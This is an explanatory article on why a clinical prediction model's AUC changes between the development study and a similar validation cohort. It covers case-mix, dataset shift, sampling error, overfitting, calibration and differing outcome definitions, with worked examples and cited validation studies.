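# Why a clinical prediction model's AUC differs between the original study and a similar cohort

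## What does the AUC measure, and when are two cohorts similar?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of some outcome from facts such as age, symptoms and blood results. The outcome may already be present, such as a clot in a leg vein, or may occur later, such as death within 30 days. Developers usually report the model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), also called the c-statistic. It measures how well the predicted risks separate patients with the outcome from patients without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the model does no better than chance.

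Other teams then test the published model on their own patients and get a different AUC, even though the diagnosis is the same and the ages are similar. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) gives an example. Its model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, built on 1,295 primary care patients, had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.76, 0.82 and 0.85 in three other cohorts. Two of those three AUCs are higher than the original, so a failing model can't be the general explanation.

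### Counting pairs

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this to radiologists and showed how to calculate the AUC from real data. The method pairs each patient who has the outcome with each patient who doesn't. A pair scores 1 if the patient with the outcome has the higher prediction, ½ if the predictions tie and 0 otherwise. The AUC is the average score. In their example, one reader rated 109 CT scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, which makes 2,958 pairs. The pairs scored 2,642 points in total, so the AUC was 0.893.

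Five patients are enough to do it by hand. Suppose two have the outcome, with predicted risks of 60% and 30%, and three do not, with predicted risks of 40%, 20% and 10%. That makes six pairs:

| | No outcome, 40% | No outcome, 20% | No outcome, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome, 60%** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Outcome, 30%** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

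Suppose we replace the patient at 10% with an older, sicker person who also doesn't have the outcome and whose predicted risk is 50%. The patient at 60% still ranks above all three patients without the outcome, but the patient at 30% now ranks above only one of them, so the AUC falls to 4/6, or 0.67. If we had instead replaced the patient at 40% with a healthy person without the outcome whose predicted risk was 15%, all six pairs would have been in order and the AUC would have been 1.

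The model, the two patients with the outcome, and the prevalence (the share of the cohort with the outcome, here two in five) were the same in both cases. The lower AUC does not show that the 50% prediction was wrong, because half of all people with a true risk of 50% will not have the outcome. An AUC therefore depends on both the model and the cohort. Substituting one patient makes almost no difference in a cohort of thousands, but a hospital that routinely admits sicker people in effect makes the same substitution hundreds of times, which can change the AUC.

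### Order and size of the predicted risks

The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but no predicted risk could then exceed 1%, so a surgeon who plans advanced surgery at a risk of 10% or more would never plan it.

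Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome rates. If 200 patients each have a predicted risk of 10%, about 20 of them should have the outcome. A real model can also rank patients well but give some of them inaccurate risks. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) tested a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. Its AUC was 0.81, and its predictions agreed well with the observed death rates up to about 15%, but predictions above 20% were too high.

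Many models, including the thrombosis model, do their arithmetic on another scale first. They add up a score called the linear predictor, which is the logarithm of the odds of the outcome, and then convert it to a probability. Debray and colleagues' score starts at −5.02 and adds:

- 0.71 for men, 0.76 for use of oral contraceptives, 0.50 for cancer and 0.42 for recent surgery
- 0.67 if the leg has had no injury, 0.53 for distended veins and 1.15 if one calf measures at least 3 cm more than the other
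- 2.43 for an abnormal D-dimer, a blood test for the breakdown products of clots

The risk is 1/(1 + e^(−LP)), where LP is the linear predictor. A man with a swollen calf, no injury and an abnormal D-dimer scores −5.02 + 0.71 + 1.15 + 0.67 + 2.43 = −0.06, a risk of 48%. If he also has cancer, he scores 0.44, a risk of 61%. A woman with no injury and no other positive item scores −4.35, a risk of 1.3%. Converting the linear predictor to a risk never changes the order of two patients, so the AUC is the same on either scale.

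A cohort's case-mix is the distribution of its patients' characteristics, including how severe their illness is and what other diseases they have. The model's linear predictor combines patient characteristics into a score, so the case-mix determines how widely the scores vary. When patients are similar, their scores are close together, which makes it harder for the model to separate patients who have the outcome from those who don't.

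External validation means testing a finished model on patients whose data were not used to build it. The validators apply the published formula unchanged. If they re-estimate its weights on their own patients, they have made a new model, and its AUC is little evidence of how well the original performs.

### Three ways for two cohorts to differ

Write X for a patient's predictors and Y for the outcome. A cohort is a sample from their joint distribution, which factors in two ways:

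P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

The first product combines who the patients are, P(X), with the risk for each kind of patient, P(Y | X). The second combines how common the outcome is, P(Y), with what patients with and without it look like, P(X | Y). *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses "dataset shift" for any difference in the joint distribution and names particular kinds by which factor changes.

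In a covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model built on younger patients and applied to older ones. If a 70-year-old with given findings has the same risk in both populations, only the proportion of 70-year-olds has changed.

In a label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. A dengue outbreak, the motivating example in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020), is a fairly clean case. More of the patients have dengue, but the disease produces the same fever, vomiting and white cell counts as before.

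In a concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes, so patients with the same recorded predictors have different risks in different cohorts. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a study of cancer recurrence, names two sources. Centres may treat the same disease differently, or their patients may differ in an unrecorded prognostic factor, such as a genomic alteration. If the model had included the alteration as a predictor, the same difference between centres would have counted as a covariate shift.

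A made-up example shows how the three relate. A model has a single predictor, a blood marker, and predicts a risk of 30% if the marker is raised and 5% if it is normal. Those risks are exactly right in the original cohort of 1,000 patients. The other rows change one thing at a time while the model stays fixed.

| Cohort | Marker raised | True risk, raised | True risk, normal | Prevalence | Marker raised, among patients with the outcome | Marker raised, among patients without it | AUC |
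|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% | 60% | 16% | 0.72 |
| Covariate shift: fewer raised markers | 10% | 30% | 5% | 7.5% | 40% | 8% | 0.66 |
| Label shift: prevalence doubles | 24% | 49% | 11% | 20% | 60% | 16% | 0.72 |
| Concept shift: better treatment if raised | 20% | 20% | 5% | 8% | 50% | 17% | 0.66 |

Covariate shift and concept shift both lower the AUC from 0.72 to 0.66, so a reader can't distinguish them from the two AUCs alone. Every prediction is still exactly right after the covariate shift, but after the concept shift the model predicts a risk of 30% for a fifth of the patients when their actual risk is 20%.

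In the label shift row, the risks for given predictors have changed too. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a cough, which is weak evidence of pneumonia in normal times and much stronger evidence during an epidemic. By a loose definition, a label shift is therefore also a concept shift. But it raises every patient's odds by the same factor (2.25 in the table), so the order of the patients and the AUC stay the same.

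Authors use these terms inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found the same term used for different concepts and different terms used for the same concept, and the inconsistency continued after they tried to fix it. For instance, *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) calls a change in P(Y | X) a label shift. A reader who sees one of these terms in a validation study should check how the study defines it.

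Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that shifts in both factors at once were rarer than shifts in only one, and called them impossible to solve. Butler and colleagues hold that joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare. They are probably right, because a different hospital usually has both different patients and different treatment. Single-factor shifts are therefore best treated as components of a real difference between cohorts.

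### What "similar" can hide

Two papers may both describe "adults with suspected deep vein thrombosis" but include rather different patients. The validation cohort with the AUC of 0.85 in Debray and colleagues' study came from secondary care, where patients have already been examined and referred. Prevalence was almost the same as in the original primary care cohort (23% against 22%), but 13% of the secondary care patients had cancer, against 6%, and only 52% had an abnormal D-dimer, against 69%. The predicted risks were also too low on average in the secondary care cohort, so referral had probably changed both the mix of patients and their risk for given findings.

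Patients who meet the same inclusion criteria can still differ between centres. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that recruited women with an ovarian tumour at 17 centres in seven countries. Mean age ranged from 43 to 56 across the nine largest centres. The tumour was malignant in 26% of women at specialist oncology centres and 10% of women elsewhere, and every model in the study had a higher AUC at the oncology centres.

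Severity can differ even between patients with the same recorded stage of disease. Butler and colleagues cite the "Will Rogers" phenomenon in oncology. When a more sensitive scan detects small spread that older scans missed, those patients are assigned a later stage, so the mix of patients within each stage changes even though no one's health has changed. A cohort of "stage II" patients from before the new scanner therefore differs in severity from one from after it.

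Patients' other diseases and their main reason for being in hospital also matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, built using general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals. Its AUC was 0.86 among patients with circulatory disease, 0.77 among those with tumours, and 0.75 in a group made up mainly of people in palliative care. Two general medicine wards could match on age and sex and still differ considerably in how many patients they admit from each of these groups.

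Cohorts from the same region can also differ over time. Van Calster and colleagues cite EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, which was tested on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% because patients' recorded characteristics had become riskier, but the share who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so someone validating the model by AUC alone would have missed most of this change.

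The source of the data is the easiest difference to overlook, because it can change even when the patients don't. One clinic may measure height and weight to calculate body mass index, while another asks patients to report them. Doctors also choose whom to test and when. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) shows that a change in those habits can alter both the recorded predictors and their relation to the outcome, even if the patients' underlying health stays the same. Subasri and colleagues saw something similar at a Toronto hospital, where the model's AUC among patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12 when the number of D-dimer tests and tests for BNP, a marker of heart strain, changed. They detected no shift at two other hospitals that had switched to a more sensitive troponin test for heart damage, although that may seem like a bigger change.

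### Reproducibility and transportability

How much we can learn from a new AUC depends on how similar the new cohort is to the original. Reproducibility is a model's ability to predict accurately in new patients from the same population, and transportability is its ability to do so in a different but related population, such as another country or another level of care. "External validation" can refer to a test of either, and Debray and colleagues' cohorts include a test of each. Like the original cohort, the one with an AUC of 0.76 came from primary care, and it had nearly the same mix of symptoms and test results, so it tested reproducibility, while the secondary care cohort tested transportability.

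If the new cohort comes from the same population as the original study, a lower AUC suggests chance or an overoptimistic original estimate. If the population differs, Riley and colleagues expect performance to change, because both the case-mix and the effects of the predictors may differ. A single validation study is weak evidence for or against a model. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation*, which examined a model for recovery after a type of brain haemorrhage, found that measured performance can depend heavily on the choice of validation cohort.

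Published studies often don't make clear what their external validation is testing. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, read 90 papers from 2021 whose abstracts appeared to report an external validation. About 56% stated specifically what kind of transfer they were testing or what the validation was for. Another 26% described this only vaguely, and the remaining 19% only discussed external validation as future work.

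## How much do AUCs usually change in a new cohort?

In reviews that collect many external validations, the AUC falls by a few hundredths on average. A single model's results often vary far more than that, so judging a gap between two AUCs requires knowing both the usual change and the usual spread.

### Relative change

A model that ranks patients at random has an AUC of 0.5, so only the part above 0.5 reflects any ability to separate them. The relative change is the proportion of that part which the model loses or gains in the new cohort:

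relative change = (new AUC − original AUC) / (original AUC − 0.5)

Debray and colleagues' thrombosis model had an AUC of 0.79 in the original study, 0.76 in another primary care cohort and 0.85 in secondary care. The relative change is the change in AUC divided by the original AUC minus 0.5. It was −0.03/0.29, or −10%, in the primary care cohort and +21% in secondary care. A relative change of −100% would mean that the model had become no better than chance at telling patients with and without the outcome apart. The same absolute loss matters more for a weaker model. For example, a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 is a relative change of −12.5%, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.55 is a relative change of −50%.

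### The average change

Cardiology has an unusually large record of validations. The Predictive Analytics and Comparative Effectiveness (PACE) Center at Tufts keeps a registry of 1,382 cardiovascular models published between 1990 and 2015. For *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, the center's researchers searched the papers that had cited these models by March 2017. They found 2,030 external validations, but none for 58% of the models.

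Both the original and the new AUC were available for 1,147 validations. The median relative change was −11.1%, and the middle half of the changes ranged from −32.4% to +2.7%. In 352 validations, or 31%, the new AUC equalled or exceeded the original. Some of this spread is due to chance, because the typical validation included only 68 patients with the outcome.

Clinicians who did not know the original AUCs also judged how closely each validation cohort resembled the original one. The last column below applies the results to a model with an original AUC of 0.80.

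| Validation cohort | Median relative change | Middle half of results | New AUC if the original was 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related: another period or place within the original dataset | −3.7% | −13.2% to +3.1% | 0.79 (0.76 to 0.81) |
| Related: a different dataset, with no clinically relevant differences | −9.0% | −27.6% to +3.9% | 0.77 (0.72 to 0.81) |
| Distantly related: clinically relevant differences, for example in setting or treatment | −17.2% | −42.3% to 0% | 0.75 (0.67 to 0.80) |

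The "related" row is the relevant comparison for a cohort that looks like the original. If the original AUC was 0.80, a new AUC of 0.73 is disappointing but ordinary, since the AUC fell below 0.72 in about a quarter of related cohorts.

Machine-learning scores for intensive care lose a similar amount. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict deterioration, only 84 of which included a test at a hospital that had not supplied development data. The AUC fell by 0.037 on average, which is a relative change of −11% for a model that started at 0.85. Individual changes ranged from −0.391 to +0.140, with 49.5% of models losing more than 0.05 and 5.5% gaining more than 0.05. The statistical method gave extreme results little weight, so the average hardly reflects the largest drops. The average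 is also weak evidence about hospitals elsewhere, because 70 of the 84 studies used one or both of two American databases.

Commercial models have a more mixed record. Epic Systems sells hospitals health record software that includes its own prediction models. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 validation studies with more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, and pools the AUCs of five models.

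| Epic model | Pooled AUC (95% confidence interval) | Epic's own AUC (95% confidence interval) | Lowest and highest single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.79 (0.76–0.80) | 0.80 (0.75–0.84) | 0.63, 0.85 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) | interval only (0.76–0.83) | 0.54, 0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 0.73 (0.73–0.74) | 0.51, 0.76 |
| Death within about a year | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) | 0.89 (0.89–0.90) | 0.71, 0.82 |
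| Missed appointments | 0.62 (0.54–0.68) | 0.77 (no interval) | 0.58, 0.65 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models fell short of Epic's ranges. The evidence is strongest for sepsis, where the relative change is between −42% and −55%, depending on which end of Epic's interval is the baseline. For readmission, the shortfall is only 0.03, and the two intervals touch after rounding. Two of the three end-of-life studies included only cancer patients, and their AUCs were 0.71 and 0.73. The third study, of people aged 65 or older, had an AUC of 0.82, so part of the end-of-life model's shortfall probably comes from testing it on a different kind of patient.

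The sepsis result is also out of date for many hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the model at four American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients, so the formula differed between systems. Version 1, which ran in the background on the same patients, had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84, so in some places it did much better than its pooled AUC suggests.

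### Differences between sites

A hospital uses a model on its own patients, so the average change in AUC at other hospitals is of limited help. If AUC fell by 0.03 at every site, the hospital could allow for the loss in advance. But when AUC falls by 0.20 at some sites and rises by 0.05 at others, the average is a poor guide to what will happen at any one of them.

Meta-analyses usually report this variation between sites, or heterogeneity, as I², the percentage of the variation in results that chance does not explain. I² was at least 93% for all five of Epic's pooled models, but it depends heavily on sample size. With tens of thousands of patients per site, chance explains so little of the variation that even small real differences push I² towards 100%.

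For this reason Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, prefer a 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the AUC at a new site is likely to fall. A common approximate formula is:

pooled AUC ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true AUCs between sites, SE is the standard error of the pooled AUC, and t is a multiplier slightly above 2 that depends on the number of results. A confidence interval for the pooled AUC leaves out τ. It narrows as studies accumulate because the average becomes more certain, but adding studies does not reduce the variation between sites.

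Patel and colleagues list 11 AUCs for version 1 of the sepsis model, with a standard deviation of about 0.063 and a standard error of about 0.019. With t = 2.26, the prediction interval is 0.65 ± 0.15, or 0.50 to 0.80, compared with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. At the next hospital, the model might be worthless or fairly good. This calculation is rough because nine of the AUCs come from one hospital network and the other two from one university.

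A prediction interval can also be reassuring. QRISK2 predicts a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, and Riley and colleagues analysed its AUC in 364 general practices. The average was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.826 to 0.833 and a prediction interval of 0.76 to 0.88. The AUC clearly differed between practices, but the model is likely to rank patients reasonably well in almost any of them.

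Other models vary more. Researchers have validated Logistic EuroSCORE, a version of the heart surgery model, 94 times, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.90. *Prognostic risk models for incident hypertension* reports AUCs from 0.537 to 0.84 for the Framingham hypertension model in other cohorts. The original Framingham study's confidence interval was 0.733 to 0.803. That interval accounted only for chance in sampling patients from the same population, but readers often mistake it for a forecast of performance elsewhere.

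Such ranges mix the work of many teams, who may have applied the model differently. De Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024) removed that source of variation in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*. Using data from 14 studies of patients with a brain haemorrhage, they repeatedly fitted the same kind of model to 13 studies and tested it on the one left out. The average AUC was 0.74, close to the 0.77 expected from the development data, but individual AUCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.84.

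Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model from Duke University in North Carolina, is a more encouraging case. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio, where its AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. The settings differed, since two of the departments were not attached to a hospital. But all four belong to one health system and the study used a single definition of sepsis, so this was an easier test than four unconnected hospitals would have been.

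It is less clear whether Sepsis Watch's AUC rose or fell in Ohio. The preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives three original AUCs: 0.882 from internal validation, 0.943 in a later group of patients and, in its discussion, 0.83. The overall AUC in Ohio was 0.92, so the relative change is +10%, −5% or +27%, respectively. It therefore helps to check which patients the "original" AUC comes from before calculating a relative change.

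### Is a model ever validated?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever permanently validated, because patients differ between places, measurements vary, and both change over time. Differences in measurement alone can change an AUC considerably. In one of their examples, eight radiologists assessed MRI scans from the same 100 patients with liver cancer and estimated the risk that the tumour had invaded small blood vessels. Their AUCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.74. The AUC of a model that uses such readings as predictors will therefore depend partly on who reads the scans.

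A model's calibration may worsen over time while its AUC holds steady, as happened with EuroSCORE. Van Calster and colleagues describe the same pattern in kidney injury models at American veterans' hospitals, where the models' AUCs stayed at roughly 0.75 from 2003 to 2012.

They also criticise two common rules for declaring a model "validated". One requires the confidence interval of the new AUC to include the original AUC, and the other requires the new AUC to exceed a target such as 0.7 or 0.8. Small studies can pass the first rule easily because their confidence intervals are wide. The second rule doesn't account for how much the AUC might differ at the next site.

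Van Calster and colleagues' argument, taken literally, would count against most medical evidence, since no number of past successes guarantees the next one. They do accept that good results from tens of varied locations would be reassuring. The important question in practice is how much a particular model's AUC varies between cohorts, which a prediction interval estimates. For a model of death from COVID-19, tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries, the pooled AUC was 0.77 and the prediction interval was 0.63 to 0.87. An AUC of 0.68 at the next hospital would therefore be poor but not surprising. It would still need an explanation, because a model can fit badly at a site where its AUC is within the usual range.

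### Why the average change is downward

In the Tufts registry, decreases in AUC outnumbered increases and ties by more than two to one. If cohorts differed only at random, increases should be about as common as decreases, so the imbalance suggests that many original AUCs were too high.

One likely reason AUCs fall in new cohorts is that developers often compare several models and report the best, and the model that comes first in one dataset has usually had some luck there. Rockenschaub and colleagues recorded the best algorithm from each study's internal validation, so the average drop in AUC they report includes this effect. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, also warn that treating an AUC of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 as the mark of a "good" model may tempt researchers to re-analyse their data until they reach it.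 Overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its development data, also inflates the original AUC.

The Tufts review found evidence that the size of the drop depends on the quality of the original study. It checked 556 models for six weaknesses, including too few outcomes per predictor and poor handling of missing data, and rated 95% of them at high risk of bias. The median relative change was −12% for those models and −0.9% for models at low risk. Only 20 models were in the low-risk group, but the difference was 17 percentage points after adjustment for other characteristics. Well-built models may therefore lose very little on average, which would mean that much of the usual drop comes from original estimates that were too high.

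Publication bias could distort the average in either direction. Patel and colleagues point out that unfavourable validations may be less likely to be published, which would make the published AUCs too high. Some authors have the opposite incentive, because a new model looks more useful if the old one does badly. In the hypertension review, 13 of the 16 studies that validated an existing model also presented a new one. Rockenschaub and colleagues saw no obvious publication bias in the intensive care studies.

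The Tufts researchers also ran 158 validations using data from clinical trials. The median relative change was −30% in related cohorts and −55% in distantly related ones, much larger drops than in the published validations. Selective publication might explain some of that difference, but trials also tend to recruit patients who are more alike than those in ordinary care, which lowers the AUC even when a model's predictions are correct.

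## Could the gap come from chance, overfitting or a different definition?

A difference in patients can explain a gap between two AUCs only if the gap is real and both AUCs measure the same thing. Small studies of identical populations often give different AUCs by chance. An overfitted model performs better in its development data than in other data, and the two research teams may define the outcome differently. Readers can check for much of this with the two papers and a calculator.

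### Chance

The standard error of an AUC is roughly the typical distance between the AUC in one study and the AUC that an unlimited number of similar patients would give. Hanley and McNeil provide a formula:

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀) }

Here A is the AUC, n₁ is the number of patients with the outcome and n₀ is the number without it. Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen patients with the outcome both score higher than one randomly chosen patient without it. Q₂ is the probability that one randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than both of two randomly chosen patients without it. Readers who have only the published AUC can use the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

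For example, suppose a study of 100 patients with the outcome and 900 without it reports an AUC of 0.75. Q₁ is 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and A² is 0.5625, so the sum in square brackets is 0.19 + 3.71 + 72.24 = 76.14. Dividing by 90,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.029. The 95% confidence interval is 0.75 ± 0.057, or 0.69 to 0.81. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small number of patients with the outcome. With 9,000 patients without the outcome instead of 900, the standard error would still be 0.028.

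The difference between two studies' AUCs includes the sampling error of both. If each AUC has a standard error of 0.029, the standard error of the difference is √(0.029² + 0.029²) = 0.041, and 1.96 times that is 0.08. So if many pairs of teams ran this study on the same population, about one pair in 20 would get AUCs more than 0.08 apart, and nearly half would get AUCs more than 0.03 apart.

The table repeats the calculation for larger studies, keeping the AUC at 0.75 and the prevalence at 10%.

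| Patients with the outcome, per study | Patients without it, per study | Standard error of each AUC | Gap that chance exceeds one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 0.029 | 0.081 |
| 200 | 1,800 | 0.021 | 0.057 |
| 500 | 4,500 | 0.013 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| 1,500 | 13,500 | 0.008 | 0.021 |

Distinguishing a real AUC gap of 0.03 from chance takes very large studies. If the true AUCs are 0.75 and 0.72, each study needs about 1,500 patients with the outcome and 13,500 without it to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference (at the two-sided 5% level). These figures adapt Hanley and McNeil's sample-size formula, which assumes equal numbers with and without the outcome, to a prevalence of 10%.

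Hanley and McNeil's standard error is somewhat conservative in this example. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, derive a newer formula that assumes the linear predictor has a bell-shaped distribution. It gives a standard error of 0.025 instead of 0.029, which reduces the required number of patients with the outcome to about 1,100 in each study. Validators who have the individual predictions can instead use DeLong's method, which estimates the standard error directly from the patients' scores and, according to Pavlou and colleagues, performed best in simulations.

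If the original study had only 100 patients with the outcome, its AUC is uncertain by 0.05 or more in either direction, so even a validation in a million patients couldn't show whether a gap of 0.03 was due to chance. Many validations are small too; Pavlou and colleagues cite a review in which just under half of external validations had fewer than 100 patients with the outcome. A comparison of two studies of that size could easily miss a real drop in AUC.

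These calculations apply to two separate groups of patients. When a team tests two models on the same patients, chance affects both AUCs in similar ways, so a paired test can detect smaller differences.

### Overfitting

Optimism is the difference between a model's AUC in its development data and the AUC it would have in new patients from the same population. Suppose 12 patients in the development data took a rare drug and, by luck, nine of them had the outcome. An overfitted model gives the drug a large weight, which improves the ranking of those patients but only adds noise in new patients.

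Developers can estimate optimism without new patients by using the bootstrap. They draw patients at random from their own data, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the original, so some patients appear several times and others not at all. They then rebuild the model on this sample and calculate its AUC both in the sample and in the original data. The AUC in the sample is usually higher, because the model has fitted that sample's accidental patterns. After a few hundred repetitions, the average difference is the estimated optimism, which they subtract from the original AUC. If the AUC averages 0.82 in the samples and 0.77 in the original data, the optimism is 0.05, and an original AUC of 0.80 becomes 0.75.

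The bootstrap correction works only if each repetition includes every modelling step. *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* therefore repeats even the choice of tuning parameters, the settings that control how closely a model follows its data. Developers who choose 10 predictors from 60 candidates and then bootstrap only the final 10 will underestimate the optimism. The bootstrap also can't correct for unrecorded choices, such as the repeated re-analysis that White and colleagues looked for in AUCs from PubMed abstracts.

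The corrected AUC is the right baseline for comparison. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) recommends it as the starting assumption when planning a validation. In the example above, a validation AUC of 0.74 is 0.06 below the uncorrected AUC but only 0.01 below the corrected one.

Overfitting also leaves a sign in the validation data. Validators can fit a logistic regression with the model's linear predictor (LP) as its only predictor:

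log-odds of the outcome = a + b × LP

The coefficient b is the calibration slope. It is 1 when the predictions are spread out by the right amount and below 1 when they are too extreme, which is typical of overfitting. With a slope of 0.7 and a = 0, patients with a predicted risk of 80% have an actual risk of 73%, and those with a predicted risk of 5% have an actual risk of 11%.

Multiplying every linear predictor by 0.7 would correct those risks without changing the AUC. An overfitted model has a lower AUC in new patients because it gives some predictors too much weight relative to others. A slope below 1 can also have other causes, for example if a predictor matters less at the new hospital or staff there record it less accurately. These causes are more likely than overfitting if the original study's bootstrap found little optimism.

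Estimating the calibration slope as precisely as the AUC takes more patients. *External validation of clinical prediction models* simulated validations of Debray and colleagues' thrombosis model, assuming its predictions were right. With about 100 patients with the outcome, the 95% confidence interval was on average 0.09 wide for the AUC and 0.46 wide for the slope. A slope of 0.8 from a study of that size is therefore compatible with no overfitting. With 200 such patients, the slope's interval was still 0.33 wide.

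A large study can rule out serious overfitting. Riley and colleagues describe a model of deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19, developed on 66,705 people. In a separate group of 8,239 Londoners, its calibration slope was 0.96 (confidence interval 0.91 to 1.01). According to *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, a further validation of that model would need about 149 patients with the outcome to estimate its AUC to within 0.05 either way, but 408 to estimate the slope to within 0.15.

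### Outcome definition

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages organs. No single test can confirm it, so researchers identify cases from combinations of test results, treatments and diagnosis codes. Several official definitions exist. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them using the same model and the same patients.

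The model was version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, had trained it on about 250,000 of its own encounters from early 2023, using the Sepsis-3 definition. From March to August 2024 the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, but clinicians did not see the scores. The study covers 198,494 encounters, including emergency visits that did not lead to admission. For each encounter, the researchers took the highest score before sepsis onset, or before discharge if the patient did not develop sepsis.

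| Definition | Main use | What marks the onset | Encounters with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) | Public health surveillance | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 2.0% | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | Culture or antibiotics | 2.9% | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | At least two signs of inflammation, with organ dysfunction | 1.2% | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |

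Chance can't explain these differences, because none of the confidence intervals is more than 0.02 wide. A change in patients or in the model can't explain them either. Moving from Sepsis-3 to ASE is a relative change of −10%, about the same as the median loss in related cohorts in the Tufts review. So if one hospital had published the 0.89 and another the 0.85, the gap would have looked like an ordinary loss of accuracy at a new hospital.

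The AUC was highest for SEP-1, even though the model was trained to predict Sepsis-3. A likely reason is that a later onset leaves time for more test results and more scores, and the AUCs were higher for definitions with later onset times. The overlap between SEP-1 and the model's inputs may also contribute, since SEP-1 relies on signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction that overlap with the vital signs and laboratory results the model uses. Dutta and colleagues did not test either explanation. Their AUCs also varied with how patients were admitted, which has more to do with the spread of risk among patients than with the definition of sepsis.

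Two studies can both use "Sepsis-3" and still date its onset differently. Mass General Brigham dated it from the first qualifying culture or antibiotic. A study at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital network in the Boston area, dated it from when a patient had orders for both a culture and antibiotics and a rise of at least two points on a short bedside score. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) concludes that such details matter.

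A change of definition doesn't always change the AUC. In *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data*, van Os, Kanning and colleagues (2022) predicted first heart attacks, strokes and similar events in 89,491 Dutch patients. They developed the model several times, identifying events by diagnosis codes, prescriptions or both, and tested every version against the same outcome. The AUC stayed between 0.66 and 0.68, but calibration suffered badly. According to diagnosis codes alone, 3.4% of patients had an event, compared with 7.5% under the full definition, so the model developed with those codes predicted risks that were far too low.

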